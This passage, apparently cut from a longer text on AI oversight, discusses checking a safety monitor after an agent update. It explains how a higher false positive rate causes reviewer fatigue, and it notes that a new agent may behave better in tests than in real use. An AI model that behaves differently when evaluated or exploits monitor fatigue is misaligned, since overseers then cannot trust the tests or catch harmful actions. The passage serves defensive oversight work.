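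They also need to run the monitor on the new agent's ordinary work. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, reviewers would get another 5,000 alerts a day, or 167 more hours of reading, and would probably start to dismiss more of the true alerts. The new agent may behave better in these tests than it will in use. So for the first few weeks after a change, the auditor should draw larger samples from real sessions, and the developer should withhold the agent's most dangerous permissions until the results are available.
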